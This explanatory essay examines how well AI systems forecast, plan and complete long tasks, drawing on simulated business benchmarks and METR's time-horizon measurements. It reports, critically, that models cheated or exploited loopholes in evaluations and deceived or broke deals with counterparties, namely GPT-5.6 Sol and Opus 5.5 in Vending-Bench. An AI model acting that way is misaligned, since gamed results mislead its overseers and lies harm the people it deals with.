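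### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose a city council is considering cutting its police budget. A plain forecast gives the chance that burglaries will rise next year. A conditional forecast gives the chance that they will rise if the council makes the cut. A causal forecast gives the difference the cut would make, with everything else unchanged.

The last two can differ widely, as with the factory owners who sought second opinions. Imagine that the local economy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that these are the true chances of a rise in burglaries:

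| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| Council cuts the budget | 65% | 25% |
| Council keeps the budget | 60% | 20% |

The cut adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a rise, whether the economy is weak or strong. But councils cut budgets mainly when money is short. If this council would make the cut 80% of the time in a weak economy and 20% of the time in a strong one, the chance of a rise is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57% given a cut and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% given no cut. Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but a council that treated the 29-point gap between them as the effect of the cut would overestimate the harm almost sixfold.

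A planner needs the causal forecast, and Astral Codex Ten describes a way to build one out of conditional forecasts. The council could ask separately about the cut in a weak economy and in a strong one, and would see the 5-point effect in both. Ten such background facts, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a human team to forecast all of them, but an AI system could do it for a modest fee. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

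The method depends on choosing the right facts. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the council's decision and the burglaries, the error remains. Adding too many facts can also mislead. For example, comparing only cases with the same number of arrests hides any harm the cut does by reducing arrests.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that nobody can check a forecast whose condition is never met, and that the forecast itself may determine which conditions are met. If an AI adviser predicts a crime wave after a police budget cut, the council will probably keep the budget, and nobody will find out whether the adviser was right. An unconditional forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, for instance if a warning about burglaries leads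 the council to hire more officers.

AI systems match superforecasters on plain forecasts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions around late 2025, they did significantly worse, as if they didn't entirely grasp what the questions meant, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the start-up Cassi replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. These sales are weak evidence of accuracy, since customers can't check the forecasts for the options they reject.

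Researchers can score causal forecasts directly in Freeciv. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game continue. In one trial they changed a nation's government to a republic, and in the other they gave a nation 500 gold. They compared each model's original forecasts with the ones it made when given the change. For all nine models, the new forecasts were on average closer to what happened in the altered game. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

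A further check on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among those nine models, was less encouraging. It scored 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the question included an "if" that changed nothing, so the wording alone didn't confuse it. With the real change to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The two results are compatible, because a model can adjust its forecast in the right direction and still badly misjudge how much will change. Lee and colleagues ran these small trials mainly to demonstrate the method. The trials suggest that AI models have some grasp of cause and effect in an unfamiliar world, but not that a planner could rely on it.

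### Forecasts about AI itself

Good forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November.

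A single miss of this kind proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters have guessed too low every year. AI's forecasting ability is an example. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the election forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. Nine months later, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. The superforecaster who writes Telling the Future had also written in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, but changed position after they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

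Even people known for expecting rapid progress have moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Over three months, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress in AI. I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would arrive in 1978, which was decades too early. The run of underestimates dates only from the past few years, and any explanation has to account for that.

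Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that there may be no special problem, because different AI abilities tend to improve together and many missed forecasts may amount to one large mistake. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, the chance that five or more will happen is about 1 in 400. If all twenty depend on whether one new training method works, they could all happen together 1 time in 20. This explains one bad year quite well, but it is less convincing for several in a row, since forecasters had a chance to adjust after each one.

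The other explanation is that the usual method of forecasting works badly for AI. Good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the Millennium Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them before November 2026, or about 4% a year. A forecaster who adjusted this rate slightly for AI would predict about 5%. That estimate is sound if the future resembles the past 26 years, but most of those years were a poor guide because AI systems had only recently begun to solve important open problems.

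This seems the better of the two explanations, and it fits the worry about habits learned from short questions. AI forecasters that follow advice like the Metaculus prompt's reminder about slow change will probably repeat the mistake people make, however much they read.

The remedy is less clear. Reasoning from a big idea, such as the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably as they grow, might have produced better forecasts for AI, but it does worse in most fields. Sempere cites a review of past futurists by the engineer Dan Luu, who found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything had poor records. Luu's list of such ideas includes the supreme importance of Moore's law. The more accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and studied their past mistakes. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem either. Experts at the Forecasting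 Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that it then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

At least one person has forecast AI well five years ahead. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of how AI would develop, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges almost entirely right. Some of its errors again placed events too late. It predicted that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that hadn't appeared by the time of that review. A detailed five-year forecast of AI can therefore succeed, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this forecast is remembered because it turned out to be right.

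A record like this is little help in forecasting events that have no precedent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction don't come from any validated method and that policymakers shouldn't rely on them. They don't extend this to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects experts' forecasts about AI. Sempere adds that forecasters may not have thought of what actually ends up happening, as was true of most people trying to foresee AI before language models arrived. Forecasters can learn from a surprise like that one, but no one would survive to learn from a failure to foresee extinction.

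## Planning: choosing steps toward a distant goal

Even a planner that could perfectly forecast the result of any plan would have to find a good one, and there are usually far too many plans to check. AI models have recently become good at finding plans in puzzles with fixed rules, but they do much worse at running simulated and real businesses.

### How far ahead a search can look

Computer scientists treat planning as a search through sequences of actions. With 10 options at each step, there are 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and a million six-step plans. A planner with time to check a million plans can look six steps ahead. On a computer a million times faster, it could check a trillion plans but look only 12 steps ahead.

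In general, if a planner has *b* options at each step, multiplying its computing power by *C* extends its search by

log *C* / log *b* steps

When *b* is 10, a million-fold increase in computing power adds 6 steps. If good judgement cuts the options to try to 2, the same increase adds about 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Even then, exponential growth in computing power produces only steady growth in depth. If computing power doubled every two years, the planner with 2 options per step could plan one step further every two years, and the planner with 10 would need six or seven years to gain a step. Relying on judgement is also risky, because the planner may dismiss the best action.

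Theory makes planning look even harder. In the classical formal version, known as STRIPS, the world is a list of facts that are each true or false. An action is possible only if certain facts hold, and it changes others. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Every known method that solves all STRIPS problems takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Twenty facts allow about a million states of the world, and fifty allow about a million billion.

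Planning is difficult partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks, the shortest solution takes about 18 billion billion moves. A child can learn the rule that generates these moves, although nobody could carry them all out.

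Bylander's result applies to a method that must handle every possible problem, including the hardest. Most real problems have structure that a planner can use, and Bylander also identified restricted kinds of planning that computers can do quickly. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which is also very hard in the worst case. Researchers have nevertheless found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. For 1.9 million places, they had found a route within 0.05% of the shortest by 2007, which is more than good enough for a delivery company. People can also change the problem to make it easier, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to work out where they are.

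### Planning without checking everything

A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges whether the resulting position is good. This judgement, learned from earlier games, replaces searching through the rest of the game. A company's managers do something similar when they aim to end the year with cash, loyal customers and no debts, without having worked out how they will use these advantages.

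Sub-goals save even more work. A 20-step plan with 10 options per step has 10²⁰ possible versions. If the planner divides it into four stages of five steps and plans each stage separately, it has only 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000 versions to check. This works only if the stages don't interfere with one another. For example, a company that wins its building permit by promising not to run lorries at night may then be unable to supply the factory.

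A planner can also pay to keep its options open, which makes exact forecasts less important. Suppose the company with the battery factory would lose $20 million from delays if the government refused its permit, but could avoid that loss by reserving a second site for $1 million. On average, the reservation saves money if the chance of refusal is above 5%. The company's analysts put that chance at 30%. Even if their estimate were off by 20 percentage points, the decision would be the same.

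Frequent replanning reduces the need for foresight in much the same way. If a vending machine's weekly sales drift at random, typically by 10 cans each week, then after *t* weeks they will typically have moved 10 × √*t* cans from where they started. An operator who fixes a whole year's orders in January will typically be wrong by about 72 cans a week in late December, while one who revises the orders every four weeks will be wrong by no more than 20, with no better forecasting skill. To do as well in December, the first operator would need forecasts more than three times as accurate.

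But revising the orders helps only if they take effect quickly. If the supplier needs 12 weeks' notice, every order relies on a forecast at least 12 weeks ahead, and the typical error is at least 35 cans however often the operator replans. How far ahead a planner must forecast therefore depends less on the plan's length than on the longest delay between a commitment and its effect. The battery company with the five-year plan can put off most decisions about its machines until year three if they take two years to arrive. The choice of site is different, because the company can't move the factory later.

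### Chess and Go

Machines have most clearly surpassed human planners in board games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so a million-fold increase in computing would add only about four moves of full search in chess and two or three in Go. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 a second, a thousandth as many as the leading chess program, Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It had learned which moves were worth considering and which positions were good. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network that plays fast chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

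*Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that chess and Go are hard in the sense that is supposed to put problems beyond computers' reach. But these games favour machines in ways that most long-range planning doesn't. The rules are fixed and known, so a program can work out exactly how a move will change the board. The goal is clear, and each practice game takes very little time or money. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, whereas a company can't build millions of factories to learn which ones succeed.

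A machine that plans better than any person in ordinary play can still lose to someone who has had time to study it. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly encircling a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

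General-purpose language models also play these games. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led rankings for chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception, in early 2026. These rankings compare the models only with one another, so they provide less evidence of how the models compare with humans.

### Planning puzzles

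Researchers write planning puzzles in a formal language, specifying the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. For example, a planner might have to send trucks between cities to deliver packages. A program then checks the proposed plan step by step, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

For several years, language models couldn't reliably solve even simple puzzles of this kind. A common test had them stack at most five blocks, with solutions of no more than 16 steps. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a dedicated planning program, and concluded that even the best models didn't plan robustly.

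In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder puzzles, some with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new puzzles of eight kinds to reduce the risk that models had already seen the answers. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

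A lead of 11 puzzles is small, and the two best systems have very different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 puzzles about making and serving sandwiches, and Scorpion Maidu only 23. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 puzzles about lifts and 31 of the 45 about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 36 and 16. Someone who used the better system for each kind of puzzle would have solved 279. A language model with access to tools could do this by running the planning program, but Corrêa and colleagues didn't allow tools.

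They also replaced every meaningful name in the puzzles with random letters. This makes no difference to a planning program, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about trucks or sandwiches. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, while Gemini's fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini often recognised familiar puzzles from their structure, so memory may have helped it. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved just seven fewer puzzles than before the renaming, so it was doing more than recalling solutions.

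The planning programs still use far less computing power. Each ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The programs are also much better at finding the shortest plan. When Gemini had to rearrange blocks, it often put them all on the table and started again, which works but takes more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test people, so the study only compares machines with each other. Nothing in these puzzles changes unless the planner acts, so solving them requires search but no forecasting of events.

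ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The human baseline for each game is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the summer. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

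Some of that jump may come from a change in the test conditions. The software company MindStudio notes that Astra could keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. A planner that loses its reasoning after every move has to start again. But anyone using Astra would normally let it keep its reasoning, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what it can do. Not knowing the rules in advance is evidently no longer much of an obstacle, at least in short games where a wrong move does little harm.

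### Simulated businesses

Running a simulated business combines uncertainty with a much longer series of decisions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so a model has to use notes and reminders to stick to plans it no longer remembers making.

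GPT-6 Astra had the best average in September 2026, $15,515, and the top score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as Astra. If the top score keeps rising at the same rate, models will need almost five more years to reach that amount. A real person running the machine for a year might well earn less than the estimate, though, because it assumes a good strategy.

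General ability doesn't fully explain the scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Yet in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $6,300 less than Astra and less than the older Opus 5. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better plan. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which made 93% as much money as Astra. *YC-Bench*, the simulated start-up by He and colleagues, produced a similar result. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million, while GLM-5 made $1.21 million at about one-eleventh of the cost.

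In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run machines at the same location, so each has to plan around rivals that respond. Three models earned less when competing with one another than when each played alone. GPT-6 Sol's average fell by 27% to $10,530, Grok 4.7's by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. Rivals can also break agreements. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

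Some of the profit comes from behaviour that might fail outside a simulation. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might know what its competitors charge, or stop dealing with a customer who lies. Chen and colleagues also criticise using a language model to play the suppliers, because it can reward promises that no real business would believe. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at persuading another language model.

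*CEO-Bench* simulates a software company, which most models drove into bankruptcy. The simulated customers follow explicit rules. Each one compares the product's quality with its price and leaves if no plan is good enough. The model isn't shown how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

The results fit the idea that replanning matters. Claude Fable 5, which had the best run, was still adjusting its strategy late in the simulation and kept a modest number of customers throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers, but it became passive once it had built up some cash and had none left midway through the simulation. These are descriptions of a few runs, so they can't establish that replanning caused the difference.

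The competitors in *CEO-Bench* respond to the company only through a fixed rule, by which they catch up faster when it improves its product for everyone than when it does so for particular groups of customers. No competitor studies the company's habits to find a weakness, as Pelrine did with KataGo. Developers can also rerun a simulated year as often as they like, so they could train future models on thousands of runs. That would probably raise scores quickly, but it wouldn't show that the models could run a business whose customers and suppliers don't follow set rules.

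### Strategy games

In strategy games, programs have faced human opponents who adapt. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate alliances in private and often betray them. It finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. These results are strong evidence that a machine can plan while people adjust their own plans in response. However, each program was trained for a single game with a fixed way to win and could not plan outside it.

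General-purpose models are improving quickly at *Slay the Spire*, a single-player game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a long series of battles. A card that helps in the next fight may make the deck too weak for the last one, so the player must give up some safety now for strength later. Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models had struggled to win at the easiest setting only six months earlier. The low win rate at the hardest setting suggests that models still make mistakes that they can survive against easier opponents.

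A planner can fail even when it is ahead. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could keep to a plan through hundreds of decisions in *Civilization*, the strategy game on which Freeciv is modelled. By the middle of the game, the model had the strongest trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory. But a nation can also win through culture, and for about a hundred turns the model didn't notice French culture spreading into every city on the map. By the time it did, it had no peaceful way to stop France. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won.

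This is only one game, but the failure is informative because better forecasting of random events wouldn't have prevented it. French culture spread slowly and visibly. Replanning can replace foresight only if the planner keeps checking for developments that its current plan doesn't cover, including ways its rivals might win.

### Real businesses and strategic judgement

In real business, nobody lists the possible actions or guarantees that the market will behave tomorrow as it did today. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had three leading models each invent and run five online businesses. Under the rules Faisal (2026) gives in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a debit card. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to deliver within 24 hours.

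All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent very little on advertising, although it turned away paying customers by reading the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 found products people would buy, such as same-day funeral programmes, but its advertising cost more than it earned. About 1.7% of people who clicked its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

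A business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen businesses, so the ranking mostly measures caution. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours, and the test was too short to show whether any of the businesses would have succeeded after a year. It does show that current models have trouble with the early steps of a business plan when real customers decide the result.

Researchers can also ask people and machines to judge strategies instead of carrying them out. In 2024, Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition to do this, and found that language models could write and assess business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But they measured the models largely against investors' opinions. Investors are often wrong about which companies will succeed, so a model could match their opinions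 perfectly and still make the same mistakes.

Epoch AI's tests, drawn from its own work, are less about business but use much newer models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that included planning research projects, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The best two models averaged 65%. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models fully met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. That last fault is serious for planning, because searching through more plans helps little if the planner can't tell which is better.

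The most direct test is to give business owners a machine's advice and measure how their businesses do. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran such a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom could ask GPT-4 for advice through WhatsApp. On average, the advice had no detectable effect on the businesses. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with much harder problems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is better evidence about how people use a machine's advice than about the quality of a current model's advice.

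## Carrying out long tasks: time horizons and reliability

Carrying out a long plan offers many chances to make a mistake that ruins it. The best-known measure of how well AI systems complete long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart of these horizons is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and that forecasters also build on it. The longest horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Success rates are much lower on real work inside AI companies.

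### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in those fields as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

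Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In March, METR (2026) set out the curve that it fits to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR fits *h* and β separately to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is roughly right for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives an 82% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of finishing a 48-hour one.

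A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model can't extend its horizon by doing many small jobs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

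### From two seconds to 16 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated many of the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table combines those figures with earlier and later ones.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
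|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
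| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high, because METR later corrected a mistake in its calculations that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to a quarter. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

Growth has sped up. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled almost eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. But the exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although mostly the same models were used for both estimates.

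The intervals widened as models began to solve nearly all the tasks in the set. METR can only estimate the length at which a model fails half the time if the set has many tasks that the model fails. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and people had been timed on just five of the 31. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that the measurement is extremely noisy and that "we really mean it". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

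Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. The cheating may matter more than either number to someone who gives a machine a long project, because they may not notice when a result only appears to meet the goal.

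On November 20, 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

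### From half the time to most of the time

Few people would hire a builder who finishes half of all houses. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to work out how long a task a model can do more reliably, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's length, just as a radioactive material decays:

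chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a 16-hour horizon would finish half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, set the formula equal to 0.8, which gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × *h*

For the 16-hour model, this is about 5 hours. The same calculation gives about 2.4 hours at 90% and only 14 minutes at 99%.

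Published time horizons drop more between 50% and 80% success rates than Ord's model predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and date from before METR enlarged its set of tasks. Naam gives the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Published 80% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model |
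|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |

One likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. For example, a model might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar programming language, and 100 hours on the rest. Ord's formula would hold exactly for each kind, but on the mixture the model would have a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, almost seven times shorter, because it would fail many short tasks that are difficult and complete many long ones that are easy.

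METR's results for GPT-5 fit this picture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied between attempts on the rest. This limits how much a second attempt can help. If GPT-5 passes half of its attempts on that last third, a second try raises its overall success from 50% to about 58%, provided someone can tell which attempt worked. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, a second try would raise it to 75%.

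Part of the gap also comes from the curve METR uses. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested the effect by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. This almost doubled its 80% horizon, to just over two hours, but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its results on longer tasks were unchanged. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to a little over four, so Ord's ratio of three may be more accurate than it appears from the headline figures.

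The two formulas' estimates differ much more at very high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes and METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report this figure for any model, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

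Ord also noticed that people's success on METR's tasks seemed to fall more slowly with length than a constant chance of failure would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Correction can make long projects feasible. Without it, a model with a 16-hour half-life has effectively no chance (1 in 2¹²⁵) of finishing a 2,000-hour project, about a year's work for one person. But if someone divides the project into 125 pieces of 16 hours, checks each one and has the model redo any that fail, the project takes about 250 attempts, twice the minimum.

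The check has to be very good, though. If it misses one failure in a hundred, about 1% of the accepted pieces are bad, and the chance that all 125 are sound is only 29%. A bad piece needn't ruin a real project, because later work often exposes it. Still, on tasks beyond a certain length, a system's success depends more on how well it or its owner detects mistakes than on how rarely it makes them.

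### Success on real work

Companies that build AI have begun to publish how often it succeeds at their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on coding agents inside the company, gives these estimates of how often the agents complete a research task on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
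| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's test would suggest. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, would complete about 70% of three-hour tasks.

The kind of work affects agents' success at least as much as its length does, so a single time horizon for "research" would average over very different abilities. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

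In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A person who corrects an agent after two hours has, in effect, split one long task into two shorter ones.

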